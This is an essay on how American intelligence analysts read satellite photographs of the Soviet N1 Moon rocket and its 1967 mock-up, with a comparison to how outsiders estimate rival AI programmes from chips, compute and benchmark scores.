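# The Soviet N1 Moon Rocket Mock-up of 1967 and the Estimation of Rival AI Programmes

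## The rocket, the satellites and the question

The Soviet Union meant to land cosmonauts on the Moon with the N1 rocket. On 11 December 1967 an American reconnaissance satellite photographed what looked like an N1 on a launch pad at Tyuratam, the cosmodrome in Kazakhstan that the Soviets called Baikonur. American analysts had watched the launch site grow since 1963, but until that month they had never seen the rocket. The object on the pad was 1M1, a full-size mock-up that could not fly. Soviet crews were using it to practise moving an N1 to the pad, standing it upright and connecting it. *The First Photograph of SL-X-15/N1-L3*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists, reproduces the picture, which shows a white payload shroud and the upper stages. The transporter waiting to take the mock-up away hides most of the first stage.

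Declassified documents do not fit the usual story that the Americans took this mock-up for a rocket nearly ready to launch. In the CIA's *President's Daily Brief* of 27 December 1967, analysts told President Lyndon Johnson that the object was "probably an engineering mock-up", and the next formal estimate moved the expected date of a Soviet landing later. NASA gives a mild version of the usual story, in which the imagery appeared to show that a flight test was close and could not reveal that the rocket was only a mock-up. American analysts did make other mistakes about the Soviet Moon programme between 1963 and 1969.

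The archives can largely show what the analysts got wrong, in which direction they erred, and what officials then did with the estimates. This history matters again because outsiders now judge artificial intelligence (AI) programmes, often foreign or secretive ones, from similarly limited evidence, such as a stated cost, a building, a count of chips, a demonstration or a test score.

### The rocket

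Sergei Korolev's design bureau began work on the N1 at the end of the 1950s as a heavy rocket for many uses. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *The N1 Moon rocket*, these included space stations, lunar expeditions and perhaps flights to Mars, and Korolev also tried and failed to interest the Defence Ministry in it as a carrier for nuclear weapons. A Moon landing became the rocket's official purpose only with a decree of 3 August 1964, more than three years after President Kennedy had set the same goal for the United States. The decree called for a landing in 1967 or 1968, in time for the fiftieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution (Day and Siddiqi, 2003, *Moon in the Crosshairs*). Korolev planned to use a single launch, so his engineers had to raise the payload that the N1 could lift into low Earth orbit from 75 tonnes to about 95. They did this partly by adding six engines to the 24 already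 planned for the first stage.

The N1 was nearly the same size as the Saturn V, the American Moon rocket. It stood 105 metres (about 345 feet) tall and measured 17 metres across at the base. According to The Space Review's *Under a Red Moon*, the Saturn V was 365 feet tall and produced 7.5 million pounds of thrust at launch, while the N1 produced nearly ten million. The N1 flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972 and failed each time. The Soviet government cancelled the lunar programme in May 1974 and released no photograph of the rocket until 1989.

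### Why build a rocket that cannot fly

The launch pad for a rocket this size is itself a large, complicated machine. It has a service tower with platforms at many heights, lines for fuel, oxidiser and power, and clamps that must meet the base of the rocket exactly. Engineers want to check that all of this fits before they risk a flight vehicle on it, and the crews need practice.

NASA had done the same thing eighteen months before, on 25 May 1966, when it rolled a Saturn V mock-up called 500F out to Pad 39A in Florida. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport* describes the plans for the mock-up, which covered the joining of the stages, the fit of the service platforms, the operation of the transporter, propellant loading and the test connections. Every dummy stage had the same layout and connections as the real one. However, according to NASA's *55 Years Ago*, the first stage had only one mock-up engine,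 with four weights in place of the others. The exercise still revealed real faults. In August 1966 a mishap during fuelling tests spilled 2.7 million litres of liquid oxygen and caused a month's delay. Engineers also learned that the black markings on the first stage absorbed enough sunlight to overheat the inside, so workers painted over them on the later rockets.

The Soviet mock-up served a similar purpose. Parts for 1M1 began to reach Tyuratam in May 1966, and workers finished assembling it in October 1967. Mounting it on its transporter for the first time, on 3 November, took fifteen hours, and the crane set the rocket down about 140 millimetres out of place. The second attempt took ten hours and went smoothly. At the pad, Day and Siddiqi report, engineers found problems in the mechanism that was to hold the rocket's supports, and had to repair it before they could fully install the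 mock-up. Mock-ups are built to reveal problems like these, though they can't reveal problems with thirty engines firing together.

The distinction between mock-up and flight vehicle was also not entirely clear. FAS records that 1M1 stayed in use until 1975 and went through four design revisions, in which engineers replaced whole stages with flight hardware or leftovers from it.

A mock-up on the pad is also loose evidence about when the rocket will fly. The first Saturn V flew in November 1967, nearly eighteen months after 500F reached its pad, and the first N1 flew about fifteen months after 1M1 reached its own. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they show why it mattered to identify 1M1 correctly. An observer who took it for a flight vehicle might have expected a launch within weeks, and would have been wrong by more than a year.

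### Film from orbit

Nearly everything the United States knew about the N1 came from satellites. *Big little rocket*, The Space Review's survey of Soviet and American photographs, contains no evidence that American intelligence ever saw the rocket from the ground, or saw its parts or the inside of the assembly building.

Two kinds of satellite photographed Tyuratam. CORONA, which operated from 1960 to 1972, swept its camera from side to side as it flew from north to south, and could photograph the whole of Tyuratam in one pass. Its pictures were coarse, and the official history published in The Black Vault's *The GAMBIT Story* (1991) gives the resolution it finally reached as six to ten feet. Resolution is roughly the size of the smallest thing a picture can show as separate from its surroundings. GAMBIT, which first flew in 1963, photographed a narrow strip that covered less than half of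 the main Tyuratam facility at a time, but in much finer detail. *Soviet Missile and Space Programs in the President's Daily Brief* (David, 2016) gives a resolution of two feet at best for the first version and better than that for the second, GAMBIT-3. Analysts could use CORONA to spot changes and GAMBIT to examine them in detail.

Vick and Day (2016) note in *Dagger of the mind* that the December 1967 picture now public came from a CORONA satellite. The base of an N1 was about 56 feet wide, so at a resolution of six to ten feet it spans only six to nine of the smallest details in the picture, which is enough to measure the rocket but far too little to inspect it. Day and Siddiqi judge that even the sharper GAMBIT pictures would have let analysts measure the stages accurately but not count the engines underneath.

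Both satellites used photographic film, which had to be returned to Earth. The satellite ejected a capsule of film that came down by parachute, and an aircraft caught it in mid-air with a trapeze-like hook, as the CIA describes in its account of CORONA. Eastman Kodak in Rochester, New York, developed the film and made duplicates. A photo-interpreter at the National Photographic Interpretation Center in Washington then wound a copy across a light table and examined it with a microscope. An exposed frame might also spend days in orbit before the capsule was ejected, since late CORONA missions lasted as long as nineteen days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold*. Day and Siddiqi describe a picture taken on 3 August 1969 that reached its interpreter in the middle of the month. The wait for film was normally days and often weeks, until a digital satellite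 launched in December 1976 cut the wait for images to under an hour, as Space From Space's *Satellite Reconnaissance During the Cold War* explains.

News of the mock-up reached the president's desk sixteen days after the satellite photographed it. By then 1M1 was back indoors. It had stood outside for two and a half weeks at most, from 25 or 29 November to 11 or 12 December, as accounts differ slightly on the dates. Sayre Stevens, a CIA analyst of the Soviet space programme, recalled that images of Tyuratam came back every few months, and on some passes cloud or haze hid part of the site. The United States saw the mock-up that winter partly by luck, since satellites could not photograph a rocket that the Soviets kept under a roof or rolled out only between missions.

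### Estimates and briefs

Analysts turned photographs into judgements about Soviet plans in several stages. The interpreters reported what they could see and measure. Other analysts, mostly at CIA headquarters, combined these reports with intercepted signals and any other evidence they had. The highest-level document was the National Intelligence Estimate, or NIE, the formal joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies on a question. An NIE drew on as many sources as possible and gave up detail for breadth. The agencies produced one on Soviet missiles every year but one on Soviet space activity only every other year, because Soviet space activity, as Day and Siddiqi put it, could embarrass the United States but hardly threaten it. Between editions, the agencies could update an NIE with a "memorandum to holders".

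Under Johnson, the President's Daily Brief ran to about eight pages, most of it in one-paragraph items. It could draw on intelligence at every level of classification, and very few people received it. David, who compiled many of the entries on missiles and space, warns that they often gave neither the source nor the context of a claim. The mock-up was the fourth item in the brief of 27 December 1967, after two on China and one on Cambodia and before Yemen and Aden.

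The difference matters to anyone asking what "the CIA believed". An item in the Daily Brief might be a first reading of new satellite film, whereas an NIE committed the agencies to a range of dates, which a historian can now compare with what happened. An analyst could write with some urgency in a brief and cautiously in an estimate without contradiction, so a single alarming sentence from a brief is poor evidence of what the government as a whole expected.

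### Four questions in one picture

Whether the Soviets are going to the Moon soon involves four separate questions. A picture of a giant rocket on a launch pad is much better evidence on some of them than on others, though it can seem to settle them all.

The easiest question to answer is whether a programme exists. A hundred-metre rocket on one of two enormous new pads, with an assembly building to match, leaves little doubt that a state is spending heavily on something.

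The programme's purpose is harder to establish. An annex to the CIA's Daily Brief at the start of March 1966 listed Moon landings, planetary probes and large manned space stations as feasible purposes of Complex J, the agency's name for the N1 launch site. The Space Review quotes its warning that certainty was impossible. The CIA had more reason for caution than it could have known, because the rocket's purpose had already changed once. Day and Siddiqi observe that the rocket was still meant for a space station when Soviet workers broke ground in 1963. It was assigned to the Moon the next year, so even a spy with perfect access to the building site in 1963 would have reported a purpose that was correct at the time but soon out of date.

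How close the programme is to working depends on which tests remain, in what order, and with what funding. Identifying the object matters most for this question, because a mock-up and a flight vehicle can look alike from orbit but appear at quite different points in the schedule.

The photograph shows almost nothing about how well the rocket would work. Soviet designers had chosen to test the first-stage engines individually and never to fire all thirty together on the ground, because they could not afford the huge stand this required. They hoped that theory would hold up in flight. So in December 1967 even the people building the N1 did not know how well it would work, and no amount of spying could have revealed it.

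A photograph of a launch pad, a construction schedule and a budget are all indirect evidence, from which an analyst infers a capability. A launch tests the capability itself. Indirect evidence can be excellent for answering the first question and nearly worthless for answering the last, so an analyst can be right about one question and badly wrong about another.

### The same questions about AI

In this report, an AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers set these through training, in which a computer processes huge amounts of text or other data and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve the model's output. Training runs on AI chips, which are processors that do vast numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The largest training jobs use many thousands of these chips in buildings called data centres.

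The usual measure of such a job is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. In outline,

training compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × training time.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40 per cent of their top speed for 100 days. That comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An outsider may be able to count the chips and look up their top speed, but usually only the company knows what percentage of that speed they reached and how long they ran. An error in either figure changes the total by the same proportion.

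Training compute measures how much computation went into a model. To measure what the model can do, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score depends on both the model and the prompts, tools and software used to test it. Most of the strongest models are available only through their developers' services, and some are not available at all. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and test.

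The same four questions apply to AI programmes with little change. The first is whether a given company or country has a serious programme to build advanced models. The second is what the programme is for, including whether the chips in a new data centre are there to train a larger model, to serve customers with an existing one, or for something else. The third is how close the next model is to being ready for use. The fourth is how well it will perform, on which tasks, and how reliably. A purchase of chips is evidence mainly about the first question and a benchmark score mainly about the fourth, though commentators often treat either as an answer to all four.

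An open-weight release reverses the usual difficulty. Outsiders can test within hours how well the model works, which nobody could do with an N1 on its pad, but they may still have to infer how much it cost to make and how many chips were used.

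## 1963 to 1967: inferring a Moon programme from its launch site

American analysts estimated when the Soviets could land on the Moon before the Soviets had decided to try. In April 1961, a month before Kennedy announced the Apollo goal, a National Intelligence Estimate gave about 1969 as the earliest possible year. Day and Siddiqi call this a guess, because the analysts had no evidence of a lunar programme and assumed that the Soviets would want one. Two years later the analysts still had no evidence, but the CIA's Board of National Estimates kept to its view that the chances were "better than even" that the Soviets would try to land before the Americans or close behind them. It said so in a memorandum of 25 April 1963, which appears in The Black Vault's *Soviet Intentions Concerning Manned Lunar Landing 25 April 1963*.

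In July 1963 Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, told the British astronomer Bernard Lovell that the Soviet Union had rejected a manned landing for the time being. He was telling the truth, according to The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs*. But by then American satellites had photographed the first work on what would become the N1's launch site.

### Barracks, a pit and two large buildings

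Photo-interpreters looked for "signatures", features of a building site that imply a particular use. A pit to carry away exhaust flames, for example, suggests a launch pad. In the summer of 1963 the new site at Tyuratam had no pit, but it had rows of H-shaped barracks, which the Soviets usually put up for construction troops before a large project. David Doyle, one of fewer than a dozen interpreters then working on Soviet missiles, recalled that the barracks showed a big workforce was coming but gave no sign of a launch facility. The interpreters called the place a "new support area".

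The site's location led the interpreters to suspect a link with manned spaceflight. Workers were cutting rough roads towards Launch Complex A, from which Yuri Gagarin had flown, which shortened the journey between the two sites from 19 kilometres to less than four. Prototype missile silos were much farther away. Three concrete plants were running by early 1964. In April, with two enormous buildings going up, the interpreters renamed the site Complex J, although Soviet workers did not start digging the first launch pad until September.

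Other CIA analysts were less sure, and in October they asked for a comparison with known missile silos. The photo-interpreters replied in the CIA's *Comparison of Complex J, Tyuratam Missile Test Center with Launch Complex K* (1964) that the pit was far larger than any silo excavation and unlike any they knew. The scale of the work suggested a large research or space programme.

This inference was sound, and it ruled out the main alternative, a missile base. It couldn't establish whether the Soviets were planning a Moon landing or a large space station, since either would need a giant rocket. In the National Intelligence Estimate of January 1965, the agencies accepted that the Soviets were developing such a rocket and considered both purposes possible. They saw no specific signs of a landing planned for 1968 or 1969, and concluded that beating Apollo was probably not a Soviet objective. In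 fact, a secret decree had made it official policy five months earlier, in August 1964.

### From the price of a launch site to the price of a programme

Soviet workers dug a second pit during 1965. By 30 August it was about as deep as the first, according to the CIA's *Briefing Board Highlights* (1965). In October the agency's Office of Research and Reports completed a detailed study of the whole site. Analysts measured the buildings on satellite photographs and applied what they knew of Soviet construction methods and prices.

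The assembly building impressed them most. They judged it the largest building by volume in the Soviet Union and probably the second largest in the world, after the one NASA was finishing for the Saturn V. It had five parallel bays, each 243 metres long, and the three tallest were 53 metres high. They inferred from this length that the Soviets could assemble several rockets at once. They also expected the building to be ready eight months before the first pad, and took this to mean that a first stage would spend six to eight months inside before a test firing.

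Day and Siddiqi describe how the analysts then estimated the cost of the entire programme. They priced the buildings from a Soviet document of 1959 on construction costs and converted roubles to dollars with a CIA report of August 1964. This gave $300 million to $360 million for Complex J, or 70 to 85 per cent of the cost of Launch Complex 39, the Saturn V's launch site. Launch Complex 39 accounted for slightly more than 2 per cent of Apollo's $20 billion. The analysts assumed that Complex J would account for 2 to 3 per cent of its own programme, and divided:

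programme cost = cost of launch site ÷ launch site's share of programme cost

The low figure is $300 million ÷ 0.03 = $10 billion, and the high figure is $360 million ÷ 0.02 = $18 billion. Both depend mainly on launch facilities' assumed share of the programme's cost, for which the analysts had a single example from another country. If the Soviet share had been 5 per cent, the estimate would have been $6 billion to $7.2 billion, and at 10 per cent it would have been $3 billion to $3.6 billion.

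Judging by the photographs, Complex J cost 70 to 85 per cent as much as its American counterpart. The calculation then assumed that the Soviets divided their money as NASA did, with the launch site taking the same share of the total as in Apollo. On that assumption, the whole programme should cost 70 to 85 per cent as much as Apollo, or $14 billion to $17 billion.

The study itself contained reasons to doubt this. The analysts thought that the assembly building might house part of the rocket factory and that the launch pads might double as test stands. NASA had put its factories and test stands elsewhere and paid for them separately. If Complex J combined these functions, it should have taken a larger share of the Soviet total than Launch Complex 39 took of Apollo's, so the estimated total should have been lower.

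An earlier American estimate, published in The Black Vault (2019), put all Soviet space spending up to fiscal year 1964 at $6 billion to $10 billion. By the October figures, this one programme would cost at least as much as the Soviets had spent on space so far. That should have been a reason for caution, though the earlier range is a poor check because it was wide mainly due to different assumptions about when the Soviets would attempt a Moon landing.

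Although the analysts gave a figure of $18 billion, they wrote that they could not identify the programme specifically. They added that the scale of construction suggested one comparable in size to Apollo.

### How powerful a rocket?

Analysts also tried to estimate the rocket's thrust, the force with which its engines would push it off the pad. Day and Siddiqi's figure for the N1's real thrust converts to 9.9 million pounds, while the commentary in *CIA's National Intelligence Estimate of March 1967*, an annotated edition of that document, gives 9.7 million.

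| Date | American estimate (million pounds) | What it described |
|---|---|---|
| January 1965 | about 5 | The unseen rocket |
| March 1966 | up to 10 | What the pads could handle |
| March 1967 | 8 to 16 | What the site could accommodate |
| June 1969 | 12 to 14 | The rocket, after satellites had photographed it |
| July 1971 | 13 to 14 | The rocket, after satellites had photographed it |

The analysts first estimated the rocket's thrust at about five million pounds, half the true value. The pit for the first pad was then only four months old, so they had little to measure. According to The Space Review's *The Soviet space program as seen from Washington, 1964–1968*, they used the same figure in their review of September 1965, reasoning that a landing would need a rocket that powerful. The figure looks like an estimate of what the mission required.

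By 1967 the analysts could see the exhaust openings in the launch pads. Day and Siddiqi suggest that the analysts guessed the rocket's diameter from these openings and raised their thrust estimate. The new range included the true value but was very wide. It also reflected what the pads could handle, so the rocket's actual thrust could be much lower, as a pad built for sixteen million pounds of thrust can also launch a rocket that produces ten million.

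Once satellites had photographed the N1, the range of estimates narrowed and no longer included the true value. The Space Review's *Peeking behind the iron curtain* quotes newly released passages of the 1971 estimate, in which the analysts said they had worked entirely from photographs and had assumed conventional propellants and roughly state-of-the-art engines. They estimated that the rocket weighed about ten million pounds at lift-off, which was more than its actual thrust could have lifted. They had probably overestimated the weight and then assumed enough thrust to lift it.

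### Expecting the Soviets to build as NASA did

NASA assembled the Saturn V upright and carried it to the pad in that position. The October 1965 study included a similar arrangement for Complex J. Photographs showed two parallel trenches, about 60 feet apart, curving gently from the assembly building towards the pads. The analysts took them for the foundations of rails for a gantry, a tall moving tower that surrounds a rocket. They supposed that crews would stack the rocket inside the gantry, outside the building, and that the gantry would then carry it upright to the pad. They thought the curve of the tracks "practically ruled out" moving the rocket on its side.

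The Soviets moved the N1 horizontally, like all their earlier rockets. The analysts' guess was more plausible than it now looks, because Korolev had wanted to assemble the N1 upright. He gave up the idea in early 1963, when his engineers found that it would need a building at least 160 metres tall. The analysts might have noticed that a hall 53 metres high was too low for a complete giant rocket, but they didn't yet know how tall the rocket would be, and under the gantry theory crews could finish it outdoors.

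This error lasted for at least a year. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Tyuratam Missile Test Center Launch Complex J*, completed in October 1966, still labels the tracks "probable gantry track" on its maps. According to The Space Review, the President's Daily Brief in March 1967 described a service tower more than 300 feet high that would pivot beside the pad. Such a tower made a travelling gantry unnecessary.

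Soviet precedent also misled the analysts. In 1965 they drew the new pad as a larger copy of the one Gagarin launched from, overhanging a single pear-shaped trench. Within months, better photographs showed a five-storey structure in the pit with three separate flame trenches. The Soviets were building the pad in the open, so further photographs could correct a wrong guess.

Before a Saturn V flew, NASA fired its complete first stage while holding it down on a huge stand at Huntsville, Alabama. American analysts expected the Soviets to do the same and searched satellite pictures for a similar stand. Sayre Stevens, a CIA analyst, remembered looking "frantically". The October study suggested that the launch pads themselves might serve as test stands, since their main dimensions nearly matched those of the Huntsville stand. Using them would have saved the Soviets $30 million to $180 million.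 But the analysts also thought that the first few rockets would probably be test-fired at another site, which nobody could find.

Stevens considered another explanation, that the Soviets were strapping together several existing SS-8 missiles, each already proven, to avoid having to test the whole cluster on the ground. NASA's booster expert told him this could not work because the thrust of so many engines would interact in too many ways, and Stevens largely dropped the idea. The theory was wrong in detail, but Stevens was right to suspect that the Soviets meant to skip the full ground test, which they could not afford. The expert had told him whether the design would work, but Stevens needed to know whether the Soviets would try it. A rival short of money may try something that a better-funded engineer would reject, even if the engineer is right about the danger.

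A smaller dispute followed the same pattern. Photo-interpreters identified one Soviet site as a rocket test facility. Other analysts objected that it was too close to occupied buildings for such dangerous tests. Day and Siddiqi side with the interpreters and think the site may have been the centre near Moscow where the Soviets tested the N1's engines and upper stages.

### Why was it taking so long?

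Stevens was also puzzled by the pace. *The Secret at Complex J* (Air & Space Forces Association, 2004) quotes him as saying, "This thing went on and on and on." According to *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 2)* in The Space Review, the Soviets were building Complex J more slowly than their missile sites, and too slowly to meet Apollo's schedule. Coming second would bring little glory, so the slow pace seemed to be evidence that they were not racing. In 1964 Stevens wrote a report arguing that a space station was the better explanation. His superiors did not publish it, nor had they published his 1963 report, in which he found no evidence of a lunar programme. He suspected that Albert Wheelon, the CIA's head of science and technology, wanted to protect Apollo. Wheelon did not remember the incident and denied that he would have worried about NASA, but said he would have wanted to be certain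 before issuing a judgement that could affect national policy. Stevens conceded that his evidence was thin.

Documents from the time are less consistent than his recollections. In an annex to the Daily Brief of 1 March 1966, the CIA told Johnson that construction had continued without interruption and with high priority. Its analysts also inferred in the annex that the launch programme was "unhurried", because the pads were so close together that the Soviets evidently did not need two assembled rockets in place at once. In October 1966, the photo-interpreters' report described the construction as relatively steady.

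The forecasts, however, support Stevens. In October 1965 the analysts thought that a first launch could come as early as January 1967. By March 1967 they expected the launch system to be ready for tests in about mid-1968, so a launch seemed no nearer than it had in October 1965. The N1 first flew in February 1969. CIA analysts recognised that the programme was slow, but The Space Review notes that they had no good explanation for it.

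Soviet records and memoirs have since shown that the armed forces controlled most of the space budget and saw little use for the N1. In 1964 the Defence Ministry cut its contribution to the launch site from 11 million roubles to 7 million, and in May Korolev warned Leonid Brezhnev that work would stop within days. He may have exaggerated because he was asking for money, and American interpreters still saw construction under way in June. More money came after the August decree, but in January 1965 the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told air force officials that the country could not afford flights to the Moon.

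The designers were also in conflict. Valentin Glushko, the leading engine designer, had refused to work with the propellants Korolev wanted, so Korolev had turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, who had less experience. Glushko then backed a competing giant rocket, the UR-700. In October 1965, the same month that the CIA analysts estimated the programme would cost nearly as much as Apollo, a Soviet minister ordered serious study of the UR-700 as a replacement for the N1. Yuri Mozzhorin, who ran the industry's main research institute, recalled that the factories were supposed to build four N1s a year but built one and a half.

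Stevens later said he had been "over-influenced" by NASA's practice of working openly through a long series of published steps. He had treated slow progress as a sign of modest aims. The Soviet government had in fact ordered a landing by 1968, then failed to provide the money and unity it required. From orbit, a struggling landing programme would have looked much like a programme with modest aims.

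### The estimate of March 1967

By early 1967 the American agencies had stronger evidence of a giant rocket, but still no picture of it. In their National Intelligence Estimate of March 1967, they judged that the Soviets could attempt a landing in mid-to-late 1969 at the earliest, but would most likely do so in 1970 or 1971. They thought the programme was "probably" still not meant to compete with Apollo's original schedule, although the Soviets might speed it up if they saw a chance of winning.

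The analysts estimated these dates from the work that remained. The pad would not be ready until about mid-1968. The rocket would then need at least a year of flights before it could carry people, and the Soviets also had to test a new spacecraft and practise re-entry at the speed of a return from the Moon. The analysts generally added about a year to the earliest feasible date to get the likely one, because long delays had been common in the Soviet space programme.

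The American estimate was more realistic than the official Soviet plan. A decree of 4 February 1967 called for a first N1 launch that September and a landing by December 1968. Nikolai Kamanin, the general who handled space matters for the air force, wrote in his diary that these deadlines were "anything but realistic". Another Soviet plan from the same period put the first launch in March 1968 and the landing no earlier than the third quarter of 1969, close to the earliest date in the American estimate.

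The analysts predicted the timetable more accurately than the method. They believed that a landing with a single rocket and conventional propellants would need much more thrust than Complex J could accommodate, so they expected two or more launches for each mission. Korolev had chosen a single launch, though some of his engineers shared the American doubts. Konstantin Feoktistov, a cosmonaut and senior designer, objected that 90 tonnes in orbit was too little when the Americans had calculated that they needed 120.

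The estimated earliest date barely changed over four years of photographs. In April 1961, when no Soviet lunar programme existed, it was about 1969. The Space Review's *Inconstant Moon* reports that a CIA memorandum of September 1965 put it at about mid-1969, and by March 1967 it was mid-to-late 1969. The construction evidence had made the analysts much more confident that a giant rocket existed, and somewhat more confident that it was for the Moon. In late 1965 an advisory panel said only that Soviet activity was "not inconsistent with" a lunar landing programme, according to the CIA's *Conclusions Reached by Space Intelligence Panel*, and the same could have been true of a space station.

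The likely date of 1970 or 1971 was still too early. In April 1968, four months after the rocket first appeared on the pad, the analysts moved it to late 1971 or 1972.

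## December 1967: the mock-up on the pad

In January 1967 the Soviet armed forces set up a unit to handle each N1 from the moment it left the assembly building. On 22 November its crews mounted 1M1 on the transporter for the second time, and a commission then cleared them to take it outside. Day and Siddiqi date the move to 29 November, but note that another Russian account puts the mock-up on the pad by 25 November, the date that NASA and FAS also give. They add that it stood there for three weeks, but the crews had brought it back indoors by 12 December, less than three weeks after either date.

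American photo-interpreters saw the transporter first. Early in December a GAMBIT satellite photographed a very large machine on the tracks just north of the assembly building, and by the next day it had gone. The interpreters identified it as a transporter and erector for the first stage of the new rocket, and perhaps the second. They measured it carefully because its size limited the diameter of the stages it could carry. It was also evidence against the gantry theory of 1965, since a rocket needs an erector only if it travels on its side.

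On 11 December a CORONA satellite photographed the mock-up on the pad. The interpreters saw what Day and Siddiqi describe as "a gleaming white object looking like a rifle bullet". CIA analysts had waited years for this rocket and called it "Big Mother" until a superior told them to stop. Now they called it "the Jay-bird". The satellite nearly missed the mock-up, which crews took back indoors that day or the next.

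The discovery caused less stir than one might expect. David Doyle, one of the interpreters, recalled that his centre was always finding new Soviet weapons, and that the first picture of a new missile submarine had mattered more. The CIA had the pictures enlarged for briefing NASA and other officials, and a model-maker added a small rocket to the agency's model of the launch pad.

### What the analysts told Johnson

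The CIA gave the rocket two short paragraphs in the Daily Brief of 27 December. Its analysts told President Johnson that satellite photographs had given a glimpse of a "model" of the huge booster they expected the Soviets to launch in the latter part of 1968. They put it at about 320 feet tall and 50 feet in diameter, slightly shorter and wider than the Saturn V. They thought it was probably an engineering mock-up for checking the pads and their support facilities, and noted that its size was close to their earlier estimate.

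The analysts said that the object was only "probably" a mock-up, and that it was "not for certain an exact model" of the eventual rocket. The second caution was sensible because a mock-up has to match the real rocket wherever it touches the pad but can differ elsewhere, as NASA's 500F did with its single dummy engine.

They did not tell Johnson how they had identified the vehicle. They did point out that the Soviets had set it up before completing structural parts of the launch area, and they took this as a sign that the Soviets were "wasting no time". The unfinished pad is better evidence that the vehicle was a mock-up than that the Soviets were hurrying. Nobody can launch a rocket from a pad that still lacks part of its structure, and there is little reason to stand a costly flight vehicle on a building site. A mock-up is most useful at this stage, while the builders can still change whatever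 does not fit.

It is less clear how unfinished the pad was. According to FAS, the Soviets completed it in August 1967, although work continued on the second pad and on clearing up the site. The Space Review reports that in June 1968 American analysts still described the complex as nearing completion. "Complete" may mean different things in the two accounts, but the clue is somewhat weaker if the August 1967 date is right.

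The picture may have contained another clue. FAS notes that the mock-up had no escape tower, the small rocket on top that pulls the crew's capsule clear in an emergency. The first N1 to fly had one, although nobody was aboard. But in 1967 the Americans could not have known that the Soviets would fit one for an unmanned test, and they might not have been able to tell from CORONA film whether one was there.

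The analysts may also have had 500F in mind, since NASA had put it through the same kind of trial the year before. Expecting the Soviets to build as NASA did had misled them about the gantry and the missing test stand, but in this case it would have led them to the right answer.

Their remark about haste has proved less reliable. The Soviet leadership was demanding speed, as its decree of February 1967 showed, but using a mock-up before the builders have finished is ordinary good practice and therefore weak evidence of how fast a programme is moving. The N1 did not fly for another fourteen months. By June 1969 the American agencies had changed their view, and wrote in the CIA's *The Soviet Space Program* (1969) that the pace at the site did not suggest "any degree of urgency".

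Analysts usually discussed parts of the Brief with Johnson and took away his questions, but The Space Review found no record of what he said about the Soviet rocket.

### Measuring a rocket from film

Interpreters could work out a rocket's height from its shadow. The Space Review's *The geometry of shadows* describes them measuring shadows on film and applying basic geometry. On level ground the rule is:

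height = length of shadow × tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon

An interpreter can calculate the sun's angle from the place, date and time of the exposure. At Tyuratam, about 46 degrees north, the noon sun in mid-December is only about 21 degrees above the horizon, so a rocket 105 metres tall casts a shadow about 270 metres long. Such a long shadow allows a more precise estimate of height, because an error of three metres in the shadow's length changes the calculated height by only a little over one metre. But at an N1 pad, three exhaust trenches, each 23 metres deep, led away from the base of the rocket, and a shadow that fell across one would have been harder to measure.

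The other method uses two photographs of the same object from different angles. In each picture the top of a tall object appears to lean away from the camera, so its position relative to the base shifts between the two. Suppose one camera looks 15 degrees forward of vertical and the other 15 degrees back. Then:

height = shift between the two pictures ÷ (2 × tangent of 15°)

For a rocket 105 metres tall, the shift is about 56 metres on the ground, large enough to measure even on coarse film. Day and Siddiqi report that the CIA used a Mann stereo-comparator to measure the height as 335 feet, or 102.1 metres. The real height was 105.3 metres, so the estimate was 3 per cent too low.

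The 335-foot figure probably did not come from the first picture, since Johnson's Brief gave 320 feet. Vick and Day found 335 feet in the Daily Brief of August 1968, beside a much sharper GAMBIT picture taken on 11 August.

| Source of the figure | Height (feet) | Diameter at base (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Brief, December 1967 | about 320 | about 50 |
| Daily Brief, August 1968 | about 335 | about 55 |
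| National Intelligence Estimate, July 1971 | 317 | not given here |
| Actual N1 | about 345 | about 56 |

The first estimate of the diameter was about six feet too small, roughly the size of the smallest detail that CORONA could show. The first estimate of the height was about 25 feet too small, which is harder to explain by blurred film. The mock-up had no escape tower, which may explain part of the difference. If the N1's full height of 105.3 metres includes the tower, the mock-up was shorter than the finished rocket, and the first height estimate was more accurate than it appears. The 1971 estimate was less accurate than the one from August 1968, although by then the analysts had several more years of photographs.

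Even a perfect measurement would have described only the outside of 1M1, where the paint could easily mislead. *The First N1-L3 SL-X-15 FSLT & TV (1M1) on the Pad Closeup* (Vick, Berman and colleagues, 1997) describes the first two stages as grey, the third as half grey and half white, and the payload as white. An interpreter who assumed that the colour changed at a joint between stages would have put the joint in the wrong place.

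Height and diameter also don't show how many engines a rocket has, how well they work or how much the structure weighs, which together determine how much it can lift. In the June 1969 estimate, the agencies wrote that overhead photography had supported their earlier judgements about the rocket, and that the rocket could put about 300,000 pounds into Earth orbit. Korolev's engineers had designed it for about 95 tonnes, or roughly 210,000 pounds, so the American payload figure was more than 40 per cent too high, even though the height estimate was accurate to within 3 per cent.

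A picture of one rocket also could not show how many the Soviets would use for each mission. The agencies still expected a landing to take two launches, with the payloads meeting in orbit. In the June 1969 estimate, they referred readers to their April 1968 update for the reasons. Day and Siddiqi could not find the reasons there and suggest that they were in a supporting document.

### The forecast after the photograph

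In their next forecast, the analysts moved the date of a Soviet landing further away, which suggests they did not believe that a rocket nearly ready to fly was standing at Tyuratam.

The April 1968 update to the CIA's 1967 space estimate was scheduled work, and there is no sign that the mock-up prompted it. The CIA's *Program of National Intelligence Estimates* (1968) shows that on 28 March the board that approved such papers listed the update as its first item for the coming quarter. The update, a seven-page memorandum to holders, is dated 4 April. *The Space Review* connects it with a general rise in Soviet space activity, and the memorandum notes that the Soviets had made more space launches in the past year than in any comparable period.

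In March 1967 the agencies had thought a landing most likely in 1970 or 1971, and possible as early as the second half of 1969. They now expected an attempt in the second half of 1971 or in 1972, and thought 1972 more likely. The earliest possible date became late 1970, and even that would take "a high risk, failure-free program". They still believed the Soviets were not trying to compete with Apollo's schedule. But they thought the Soviets would probably send people around the Moon without landing, partly to lessen the effect of an American success.

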